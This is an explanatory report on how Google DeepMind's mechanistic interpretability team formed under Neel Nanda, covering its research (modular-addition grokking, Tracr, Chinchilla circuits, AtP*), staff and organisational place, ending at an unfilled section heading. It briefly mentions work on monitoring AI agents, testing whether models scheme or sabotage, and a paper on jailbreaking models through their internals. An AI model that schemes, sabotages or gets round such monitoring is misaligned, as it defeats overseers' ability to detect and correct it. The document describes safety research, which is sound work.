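# How Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team took shape under Neel Nanda

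## What existed before Neel Nanda joined, and what did Nanda bring?

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a small team that studies how language models work internally, to make AI safer. Neel Nanda leads the team but did not found it. He joined as an individual researcher in 2023, when Vladimir Mikulik was its lead and it had already released a research tool. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe its work under the name Language Model Interpretability, while Nanda calls it the mechanistic interpretability team. Its uses for model internals include detecting deception and monitoring deployed systems for harmful behaviour, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by MATS, the research training programme in which he supervises newcomers to AI safety.

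A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs.

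This kind of study is necessary because no programmer writes the method that a network ends up using. On the podcast AXRP in February 2023, Nanda compared the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. Other kinds of interpretability have more modest aims. Tom McGrath, an early interpretability researcher at DeepMind, explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* that some methods relate a model's inputs to its outputs and others build a simpler substitute model, while mechanistic interpretability examines the parts of the original model.

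### A worked example: addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, they run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads (parts that move information between positions in the input) and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

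The network soon answered every training pair correctly and still failed on the others. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda worked out from the weights what the network had learned, and the answer was trigonometry. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle, where going past a full turn leads back to the start, just as the modulus requires. The computation has three steps, for a frequency w = 2πk/113 with k a whole number:

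1. The embedding, which converts each input number into a list of values, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into the matching expression for sin(w(a+b)).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The candidate's score is the sum of these cosines over several values of k.

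A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns. For a = 70, b = 60 and c = 17, a+b−c is 113, so the angle is 2πk, or k full turns, and the cosine is 1 for every k. Because 113 is prime, no other candidate c gives a whole number of turns at any of the frequencies used.

A single frequency would rank the right answer first, but only by a very small margin. At k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. The network in the paper's main experiment used five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores well on one of them scores badly on another. The scores below weight each frequency equally, though the trained network weights them somewhat unequally.

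| k | c = 17 (correct) | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1.000 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1.000 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Sum | 5.000 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

To check that the explanation was not a coincidence, Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence in different parts of the network. The embedding had appreciable strength at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores were almost entirely a mixture of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with under 0.55 per cent left over. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of their variation.

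The strongest evidence came from ablations, experiments that delete part of a computation and measure the change in the loss, the error score that training reduces. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the remainder was noise. Deleting the ten patterns from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers.

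Once they knew the mechanism, the researchers re-examined the sudden jump by tracking how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the trigonometric circuit, while its results on unseen pairs stayed flat. Those results jumped afterwards, as weight decay, which pushes the network towards smaller weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

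This matters for safety because large models sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and an internal measure might give warning. But the paper's authors could not predict when a jump would come, their analysis took a great deal of manual work, and their measures apply to one task in small networks. The mathematics also does not carry over unchanged to other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on other group operations, describes Fourier transforms, which split a pattern into frequencies, as specific to modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that even for the same addition task, different training settings produce different circuits.

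However, the result for the original network has held up. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats modular addition as fully reverse-engineered and extends the approach to multiplication, which earlier researchers had found much messier. It looked messy because they used the version of the Fourier transform that suits addition. With the version that suits multiplication, a small set of frequencies appears again, and the network converts multiplication into addition using logarithms.

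### Interpretability at DeepMind before 2023

McGrath joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and began working on interpretability there. In 2021 he and colleagues published a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary, AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and reinvented human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000.

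In 2022 the Alignment team, under Rohin Shah, was developing tools to understand how large language models work, along the lines of research at Anthropic, a rival AI company. It was also looking for a satisfying explanation of grokking. The team had not yet published its mechanistic interpretability work. In 2023 Mikulik led a mechanistic interpretability subteam within the Alignment team. The Alignment team considered the subject one of its particularly big bets and planned to use it to detect misaligned reasoning by examining what happens inside a model.

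The other possible founder is McGrath, not Nanda. Goodfire, the interpretability company McGrath later co-founded, said when it announced its first $7 million of funding that he had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Elsewhere, Goodfire refers more loosely to "founding members of interpretability efforts" at Google DeepMind. A funding announcement is not a neutral source, but the claim is compatible with Mikulik's role, since one person can start a team and another lead it.

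The two men worked together on Tracr, the subteam's first widely available tool. When researchers explain what a trained network does, they usually have no known correct answer to check the explanation against. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Tracr* with a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. A researcher can then apply an interpretability method to that transformer and see whether the method recovers the program. Mikulik had the initial idea, David Lindner led the project, and McGrath and Mikulik advised on its direction.

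The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. One program computes, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of symbols so far that are the letter x. In the compiled model, a layer of neurons marks every x with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. For the sequence x, a, c, x, the last output is 0.5. Another program sorts numbers by counting, for each number, how many others in the sequence are smaller. That count gives the number's place in the sorted order, and a second attention layer moves it there.

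Tracr's compiled models reserve separate space for every variable, while trained networks appear to pack many features into fewer dimensions, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more like trained ones by compressing them. The letter-counting model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance. The sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but it switched to a different way of encoding each number's target position. Its internal values no longer matched the original's, so researchers could no longer use the original to check explanations of the more realistic compressed model.

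The authors advised readers to treat success on Tracr models as the minimum a method should achieve. Other researchers used Tracr, in one case to evaluate a technique for finding circuits automatically. But Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported only "a few cases" of use, fewer than the team had hoped for. They attributed this to how much Tracr's models differ from models "trained in the wild". The team had known of that risk from the start but had expected it to matter less.

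### Nanda's route to the team

On his personal site, Nanda lists three internships in the year after he graduated in 2020, at the Future of Humanity Institute (which studied long-term risks to humanity), DeepMind, and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI. He says he came away from that year convinced that the risk from powerful AI was worth devoting his career to. He began contributing to interpretability in his next job, at Anthropic, where he worked on language models under Chris Olah, one of the field's founders.

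Two papers from that period became common reference points. One was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), with Nanda as second author. It gave researchers a simpler way to describe a transformer, treating the network as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and each attention head as a separate unit whose contribution adds to the others. Lindner and colleagues adopted this description when they designed Tracr, so DeepMind's subteam was using Nanda's work before he joined.

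The other paper, on induction heads, described a circuit that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. The team found this circuit in two-layer models, and Nanda told AXRP that they had since found it in every transformer they had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). That was useful evidence that findings from toy models can hold in larger ones, although Lindner and colleagues point out that later work had to revise the account of what these heads do even in small models.

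Nanda then left Anthropic and worked independently. The grokking paper dates from this time. According to its statement of contributions, Tom Lieberum built the minimal version of the experiment and noticed the surprising periodicity inside the network. Nanda reverse-engineered the algorithm, found most of the evidence for it and devised the two measures of progress. Lawrence Chan checked how far the results held in other small networks. Nanda wrote that the investigation would never have happened without the mentorship of Olah and the Anthropic team.

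Nanda spent much of his remaining effort making the field easier to enter. He created TransformerLens, a software library that lets researchers load a language model, record its activations and alter them partway through a computation, as ablations require. His list of 200 open problems gave newcomers concrete places to start. He also wrote a glossary of the field's jargon and recorded video walkthroughs of papers and of live research. Unlike the papers, these resources added no findings, but they reduced the amount a beginner had to build or work out before trying an experiment.

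Nanda already knew some of his future colleagues. Mikulik had pair-programmed with him during the grokking project, and the paper thanks Shah and János Kramár, one of Tracr's developers, for correspondence and feedback. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher. The lead decided to step down a few months later.

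Shah's team soon built on the grokking result in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), which used the trigonometric algorithm as its example of a circuit that generalises and compared it with circuits that memorise, to explain why a network would switch from memorising to generalising. The theory correctly predicted several new phenomena. But Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their hope of improving safety by understanding training in this way had mostly not been realised, and that they had decided to invest no further in that line of research.

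## How did Nanda become the lead, and who makes up the team?

Nanda probably took over from Mikulik between mid-2023 and April 2024. Neither Nanda nor DeepMind appears to have published an exact date, and there may not be one, since Nanda describes the change as gradual.

In February 2023 Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, said that Nanda would join DeepMind's language model interpretability team around the time the episode came out. DeepMind listed Mikulik as the lead that year. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the lead decided to step down "a few months after I joined", which suggests mid-2023, and that he moved into the role over the following months. He did not name the lead or give a reason for the decision.

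The date by which Nanda had become lead is less certain. The host of The Inside View introduced him as a research engineer in *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking*, a podcast episode released on 21 September 2023, though it may have been recorded earlier. On 19 April 2024, Nanda published *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* on behalf of the whole team. A team member could do that without being the lead, but it suggests that he had taken over by then. He was definitely the lead by 21 July 2025, when Robert Wiblin introduced him in an interview recorded for 80,000 Hours as the person who runs the team.

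Wiblin wrote that Nanda took the job with no management experience, but Nanda had supervised researchers. According to The Inside View, he had mentored nine people at once through MATS, then called SERI MATS. Nanda said he had not known whether he would be a good lead but thought the risk was low, because if he did badly he could step down and DeepMind could choose someone else.

Mikulik may have stayed at DeepMind after giving up the role. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a catalogue of the lab's safety research, lists him as a co-author of DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, but papers sometimes credit people who have already left.

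### Research during the change of lead

Mikulik and Nanda were among the co-authors on *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, July 2023), which tested whether existing circuit analysis methods would work on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Earlier circuit studies had used much smaller models. A well-known one, which Arthur Conmy co-wrote before he joined the team, traced how a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, about 1/600 as many as Chinchilla, handles a grammatical task.

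The researchers used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school and university subjects. To answer one, a model must know which answer is right and also produce the matching letter. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version was poor at producing the letter. It scored 26 per cent when marked on the letter, hardly better than guessing, and 32 per cent when marked on the text of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68 per cent on the letter and 65 per cent on the text. The researchers studied how the model gets from the answer to the letter, and left aside how it knows the answer.

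They began by looking for the components that push the output towards the correct letter. After a scaling step, the components' contributions add up to the score of each possible next word, so a single run is enough to measure every component's direct contribution. They compared each component's contribution to the correct letter with its average contribution to A, B, C and D. If a head adds 3 to the score for B and 1 to each of the others, the average is 1.5, so the head's net effect on B is 1.5. Across 128 prompts, 45 of the model's 5,200 components (32 attention heads and 13 neuron layers) accounted for 80 per cent of the positive effect.

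A component can also act indirectly, by changing what later components do. To measure the total effect, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on one question, replaced one component's activation with its value from a question with a different correct letter, and measured how far the output moved towards that letter. The total effects matched the direct ones only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain. One head in layer 24 mattered mainly through its effect on later heads. It moved information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where those heads used it to choose the letter.

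The researchers called those later heads "correct letter" heads. Each one looks back at the four letters, focuses on the correct one and copies it to the output. The signals that control where a head looks, and what it copies, could be compressed to three dimensions each without loss of performance. The compressed signals seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "second item". But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explained only part of what the heads did.

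Shah and colleagues later said the study's key contribution was showing that circuit methods scale. That is fair for finding the important components, but working out what those components represent was much less successful, even on a narrow task and on six subjects chosen because Chinchilla did well at them.

In *Fact Finding*, the team studied how a model recalls facts, the kind of question the Chinchilla study had set aside. They aimed to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model's early layers compute facts packed together in superposition. Shah and colleagues wrote that the project did not achieve this. It did produce further evidence of superposition and rule out some simple hypotheses about how recall works. It also gave later researchers a useful way to think about the early layers. A model often reads a name as several tokens (words or word fragments), and the early layers appear to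 combine these into a single representation that depends relatively little on the text before the name.

### AtP\* and the cost of testing every component

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. That is manageable for 45 components, but not for the 2.7 billion that Chinchilla has on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron at each position counts as a component. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues studied a shortcut called attribution patching (AtP), which Nanda had described in 2022, before he joined DeepMind. Nanda was the last of the paper's four authors. That place often goes to a project's senior researcher, and on the Chinchilla study it had gone to Mikulik.

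AtP estimates the effect of a replacement without carrying it out:

estimated effect = (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first prompt) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. If an activation would go from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. AtP takes little compute because it needs only three passes through the network to estimate the effect of every component. Two forward passes, one for each prompt, produce the activations. One backward pass then calculates all the slopes through backpropagation, the method used to calculate slopes during training. Researchers can then rank the components and use real activation patching only on those near the top.

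The weakness of AtP is that it treats the network's response as a straight line. Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which this makes an important component look unimportant:

- **Saturated attention.** When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change makes almost no difference, so the slope is close to zero. A large change could still move the head's attention elsewhere. The improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention exactly and uses slopes only for the rest of the network.
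- **Cancellation.** Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9.5, for a true total of 0.5. If AtP overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5 per cent, its estimate of the total is 0.025, which is 20 times too small. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking a different layer each time so that the two effects no longer cancel in every estimate. It then averages the sizes of the estimates.

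These corrections take more compute, but the total is still tiny compared with patching everything. The last column of the table gives the compute for Chinchilla, which has 80 layers, based on the paper's formulas. It excludes the runs needed to check the top-ranked components.

| Method | Passes for one pair of prompts | Chinchilla, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component | About 2.7 billion |
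| AtP | Two forward, one backward | 3 |
| AtP\* | As AtP, plus the equivalent of up to two forward passes and one backward pass per layer | About 85 |

In the paper's tests, AtP found the important components with less computation than any of the alternatives tested, and AtP\* improved on it. On one task in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, most of the improvement for attention components came from the attention correction. The evidence for cancellation was weaker. The paper highlighted three components that the second correction had recovered. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation would predict, but the third had no direct effect. Because AtP\* can still miss components, the paper also provided a statistical check, in which researchers patch random groups of the low-ranked components to see whether any important ones remain.

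### The people

János Kramár and Tom Lieberum provide the most continuity with the team's early days. Kramár helped build Tracr, worked on the Chinchilla study and AtP\*, and was still publishing with the team in June 2026. Lieberum was first author of the Chinchilla study and, in 2024, of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as combinations of learned concepts).

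Conmy says he joined in 2023, after spending time at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and taking part in MATS. His publications page lists Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Lewis Smith as co-authors on the team's April 2024 update. Smith also wrote in a post of his own that he was on the team. Smith and Rajamanoharan were joint first authors of a 2025 update on the team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

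Callum McDougall, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai joined later. McDougall had already written a paper with Conmy, McGrath and Nanda in 2023, and his name appears on team updates from 2025. Nanda persuaded Engels to leave his interpretability PhD a few years early to join the team, and described him as a recent hire in July 2025. Chughtai was still at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, when Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January. Later that year he co-wrote Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post explaining the team's change of strategy.

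The dates below come mostly from papers and posts, so some people may have joined earlier than the table suggests.

| Person | Earliest sign of work with the team | Most recent sign |
|---|---|---|
| János Kramár | 2023, Tracr | June 2026, joint paper |
| Tom Lieberum | July 2023, Chinchilla study | 2025, Gemma Scope 2 |
| Arthur Conmy | 2023, his own site | June 2026, joint paper |
| Senthooran Rajamanoharan | April 2024, team update | June 2026, joint paper |
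| Lewis Smith | April 2024, team update | 2025, team update |
| Callum McDougall | 2025, team update | June 2026, joint paper |
| Josh Engels | By July 2025, Nanda's interview | June 2026, joint paper |
| Bilal Chughtai | 2025, strategy post | June 2026, joint paper |

Someone may still be on the team despite a gap in this record, or may have stopped working on interpretability despite a recent paper. Conmy, for example, ran the team's applied work in 2025, but on his site in June 2026 he described his job as post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and referred to interpretability as earlier work. His career history on the same page still placed him on the Language Model Interpretability team.

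### MATS as a source of research and recruits

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he takes on about eight MATS scholars roughly every six months. They work in pairs, and each pair has one project and a weekly 90-minute meeting. In July 2025 he had about 16 scholars, because he finds it hard to get people to move on. The scholars write the code, which he often does not read. He helps them choose questions and experiments, because this skill takes years to learn but little time to use. This lets him supervise many projects but leaves most of the checking to the scholars.

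Shah and colleagues reported in 2024 that Nanda's MATS stream had led to more than ten papers, including one on jailbreaking models cheaply by using their internals. In July 2025 Wiblin said Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years, and thought seven of them were working at leading AI companies. In 2026 MATS put the number of scholars Nanda had worked with at about 60. The counts may not cover exactly the same people, because Wiblin's was not limited to MATS.

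Several members of the team first worked with Nanda in this way. He describes Conmy as one of his MATS alumni. McDougall's 2023 paper with Conmy, on attention heads that discourage a model from repeating earlier words, came out of the same stream. So did Chughtai's first-author paper *A Toy Model of Universality*, the follow-up to the grokking paper. Joint projects let Nanda see how someone works before hiring comes up. Members of the team now help supervise scholars too. Rajamanoharan did so with Nanda in the ninth round of MATS, and Engels in the tenth.

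DeepMind supports this kind of outside work. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) encouraged staff who value external research to advise on it, partly because some projects gain little from being done inside a leading AI company. They added that many alumni now work full-time on safety, some at DeepMind and others at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

### How large is the team?

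The best available figure for the team's size is about eight people, based on Wiblin's remark in July 2025 that Nanda was leading "a team of I think eight people now". Nanda did not correct him, but it is unclear whether the number included Nanda. In the same interview, Nanda estimated that Anthropic's interpretability team, which he had joined as roughly its fourth member, had grown to more than 25. Shah and Farquhar gave no figure for the interpretability team in their July 2026 summary or in that month's hiring post.

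The number of authors on the team's papers is not a reliable guide to its size. AtP\* had four authors, including Shah, whose responsibilities went well beyond interpretability. The June 2026 paper had 14, but it was a collaboration with another group, and four of the 14 were advisers. Other papers list MATS scholars, who are not DeepMind staff, as authors.

The 2025 update on sparse autoencoders comes closer to a list of the team, with eight authors: Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy, McDougall, Kramár, Lieberum, Shah and Nanda. The total is still eight, the same as Wiblin's figure, if we leave out Shah, who was Nanda's manager, and add Engels, whom Nanda had hired by July. The match could be a coincidence, because Chughtai also joined that year and the update may not have included everyone on the team.

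## Where does the team sit inside Google DeepMind, and who sets its direction?

The interpretability team is part of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Nanda reports to Rohin Shah, who leads ASAT. The two have a good deal of freedom to decide what the interpretability team studies, but much less say over whether Google uses the results in Gemini, its main family of AI models.

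### From two alignment teams to one

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. In 2022 two teams split the work, Alignment under Shah and Scalable Alignment under Geoffrey Irving. Roughly, Shah's team looked for new approaches and Irving's tried to make the promising ones work on the largest models.

Shah's Alignment team ran many small projects and relied mostly on conceptual arguments to judge whether an idea could scale. Irving's Scalable Alignment team had fewer projects, and its main idea was to make AI systems criticise themselves or each other, for example in a debate before a human judge, so that people could catch errors they would otherwise miss. Both teams had a use for interpretability. Irving's team wanted to check that a model's explanations matched its real reasoning, but the mechanistic interpretability subteam was part of Shah's team.

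On 20 April 2023, soon after Nanda was due to join, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. In the announcement from Google DeepMind (2023), chief executive Demis Hassabis put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of a new board to oversee the lab's research. Kavukcuoglu has since taken over running the whole lab.

By August 2024 the two alignment teams had become ASAT, which Shah and colleagues described as having two parts. AGI Alignment included the mechanistic interpretability subteam. Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous capabilities and worked on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for anticipating and reducing severe risks from its most advanced models. Anca Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led ASAT, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor.

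### Dragan and the wider organisation

ASAT was part of a larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation. Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was leading that organisation by August 2024. The organisation's two other groups were Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for the current Gemini models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which studied how to align models with people who hold different values and viewpoints.

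Dragan may well still lead the organisation, but the evidence is limited. In July 2025 Nanda named her and Shah among the DeepMind safety leaders he respected. Her profile on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI gives her title as Director of AI Safety and Alignment. The profile was online in July 2026 but is undated, so it could be out of date.

DeepMind may also have moved some safety work closer to model development. According to *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, a Google DeepMind job advert circulating in March 2026, the lead programme manager for safety belongs to a "Post-Training & Alignment" team and coordinates both Gemini's safety work and AGI safety research. The arrangement may reflect a wider reorganisation, or only the way DeepMind groups its programme managers.

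Google DeepMind's leadership changed on 5 August 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis was becoming the lab's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google AI shake up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) suggested that the change could focus the lab more on products, since Kavukcuoglu had worked more closely than Hassabis with Google's cloud business.

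It is too early to tell how this will affect ASAT. A lab closer to its products might adopt safety techniques faster, or it might be less willing to support research on future systems. The group had kept its name as of 14 August, when Google was recruiting for it through the job listing *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026).

### ASAT in July 2026

Farquhar and Shah wrote that ASAT deals with more severe harms, from more advanced AI, than the rest of Google DeepMind does. In their summary of its recent work, Shah and Farquhar divided its research into seven areas:

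| Area | Main work |
|---|---|
| Agent control and monitorability | Monitoring AI agents for harmful behaviour and keeping their written reasoning readable |
| Deep alignment | Aligning current Gemini models in ways likely to carry over to future ones |
| Language model interpretability | Understanding models scientifically and using that knowledge to make them safer |
| Amplified oversight | Helping people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves |
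| Alignment evaluations | Testing whether models tend to sabotage or scheme |
| Frontier safety | Assessing severe risks from Google's models and helping to reduce them |
| Causal alignment | Working out what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals |

Two of these areas have changed a good deal since 2024. ASAT used to do much of the frontier safety work, but many teams across Google now share it. Deep alignment is relatively new. ASAT previously avoided Gemini's day-to-day priorities, because working on them took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works on them directly, partly because Shah and Farquhar think current models may resemble the ones that will speed up AI research.

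The interpretability team runs its own projects and also supports other parts of ASAT. For example, it investigated AI agents that compare two versions of a model and report how a change in training affected the model's behaviour. Several deep alignment projects have used this work.

### How large is ASAT?

ASAT probably had about 40 to 50 people in mid-2024. DeepMind does not appear to have published a headcount, so this is an estimate from an earlier count and two growth rates. In 2022 Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind safety researcher, counted 20 to 25 full-time staff in the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams, excluding those working on strategy and governance. Shah and colleagues reported growth of 39 per cent in 2023 and a further 37 per cent in the first part of 2024:

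- Low estimate: 20 × 1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 38
- High estimate: 25 × 1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 48

The calculation assumes that the teams were still the same size at the start of 2023, and that the growth rates apply to the same group of people Krakovna counted. The second assumption is weaker. If the 2023 starting figure included frontier safety staff whom Krakovna left out, the true total would be higher.

ASAT has recruited since then, in early 2025 and July 2026, but the estimate cannot be updated without figures for hires and departures. Shah indicated in a December 2025 interview with Wiblin that DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. If ASAT had stayed the same size until mid-2025, the interpretability team's eight or so people would have made up 17 to 21 per cent of it. The share would be smaller if the rest of ASAT had grown.

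### Who chooses the research?

ASAT mostly lets researchers choose their own projects. In 2022, members of the Alignment team needed to convince their manager that a project was worth doing and find enough colleagues to work on it. In early 2025 Shah described much the same arrangement for ASAT, except that researchers had to convince him. Frontier Safety was a partial exception, because its staff more often received specific tasks.

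Shah still has a lot of influence. He guessed that his views drove roughly half of the team's priorities, though he called the number completely made up. Part of that influence came from his formal authority, and the rest came from persuading people or from people deferring to him. He preferred projects that DeepMind would eventually want to put into practice, or that needed something only a leading lab has, such as a lot of computing power or access to the best models' weights. He was more likely to suggest that staff pursue other important ideas with outside collaborators or through MATS.

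The applied interpretability subteam, which Nanda's team set up in 2025, had the narrower job of using model internals to make Google's deployed models safer. Conmy ran it day to day, but its members formally reported to Nanda, who was closely involved as an adviser. Conmy, Nanda and Shah set the strategy together, and Conmy usually had the final say.

The subteam started very small, with Conmy looking for a first colleague. New members could expect to spend about half their time on new research and half on applying existing methods, with much less freedom than in a typical PhD. They might have to apply a known technique because Google needed it soon, but the three leaders were to choose such projects for their value to AGI safety, not for commercial reasons. It is unclear who has run the subteam since Conmy moved to post-training, or whether it still exists as a separate unit.

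### Getting a technique into Gemini

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the safety team has "quite a lot of autonomy" over what it works on. If its members expect a problem to become urgent in six or twelve months, they can start preparing immediately. Getting the resulting technique into a deployed model is much harder, because other people make that decision.

According to Nanda, those people care whether the technique solves a problem that matters to them, whether it makes the model worse in other ways, how much it adds to running costs, and how hard it is to build in. Academic papers often neglect the side effects. For example, a monitor that detects requests for help with cybercrime must almost never flag ordinary users. If it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand, it would flag a million in every billion.

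The work of adding a technique to a model's code can matter more than the computing power the technique uses. Nanda's example was a hypothetical "Golden Rule Gemini", in which researchers find the model's internal concept of being ethical and turn it up. The extra computation would be trivial, but the researchers would have to change complex, highly optimised code that many other teams also use, and each team would need to check that the change broke nothing. A separate classifier that only reads the model's output text would meet less resistance.

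Before the applied subteam began hiring, Conmy had worked with Gemini Safety on safeguards that use the internals of deployed models. These safeguards enforced ordinary content policies rather than protecting against catastrophic risks, but Conmy had to solve several awkward problems in the code that runs the models, and later safety projects could reuse the solutions. Nanda advises safety researchers to look for techniques that help with a problem the company already has, because other teams will then support them.

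Shah gave Wiblin a similar explanation. Gemini is a single set of weights that must meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, running fast and handling many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with any of the others. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't solve every problem. So DeepMind can make only a few safety improvements at a time, though Shah thinks its leaders do care about safety.

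For this reason, Shah advises people who want to influence AI companies to treat them as apathetic, not hostile. He suggests telling a company exactly what it needs to do and showing that this will not damage anything else. He also said that ASAT's main difficulty had shifted from finding good ideas to implementing them, so it increasingly needed software engineers. ASAT had already set up a small engineering team under Vikrant Varma to speed up everyone's research.

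The Frontier Safety Framework gives safety staff another way to get things done. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the protections Google intends to have in place when a model reaches them. Shah and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the framework did not include commitments. Nanda thinks such frameworks create "managed crises", which give a company a reason to prepare early. He cited Gemini 2.5 Pro, which triggered an early warning for its ability to assist cyberattacks and prompted a lot of interest in developing protections before the capability became dangerous.

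### Can researchers steer a large company from inside?

Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, is more doubtful about how much researchers can achieve inside a company. Wiblin put two of her arguments to Nanda in the July 2025 interview, and they appear below as Wiblin summarised them.

Barnes thought many researchers would have more freedom to pursue some kinds of work outside the leading companies. She was also pessimistic about technical people who join a company hoping to influence its major decisions. They would need to spend much of their time talking to colleagues and building agreement, but machine learning researchers spend most of their time on research and may not be good at internal politics.

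Nanda agreed that this was partly true, and that joining a company without a plan was far from the best way to help. But he thought most safety researchers did not need to steer the company themselves. At DeepMind, a few senior people deal with the rest of the organisation. Others help them by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper, or writing the code, because a manager can approve finished code much more easily than a request for engineers' time. He considered Shah very influential, largely because decision-makers trust him as a technical adviser who does not exaggerate risks.

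Nanda pointed out that ASAT knows what the Gemini teams look for, including internal tests that outsiders may never see. He advised outside researchers to talk to company safety staff throughout a project instead of presenting them with a finished technique. He also argued that a large company leaves many useful things undone because nobody has the job of looking for them. A safety team can therefore make a difference even when its proposals would benefit the company commercially.

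Nanda's answer is a good defence of joining a strong safety team, but it also supports much of Barnes's point about individual researchers. If their influence passes through a few senior people, it depends on those people staying in their jobs and on the company's leaders continuing to listen to them. The leadership change in August 2026 could therefore matter to the interpretability team even if its own reporting line stays the same.

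Some evidence suggests the arrangement has worked so far. Shah and Farquhar reported that Google now uses probes in Gemini to guard against misuse, which required changes to many parts of the system. They credited the Frontier Safety Framework with getting Google to start on such protections well before it needed them. Both work at DeepMind and may overestimate their team's influence, but the probes are an example of the interpretability team's research reaching a product.

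## What is the team for, and why did its purpose change?
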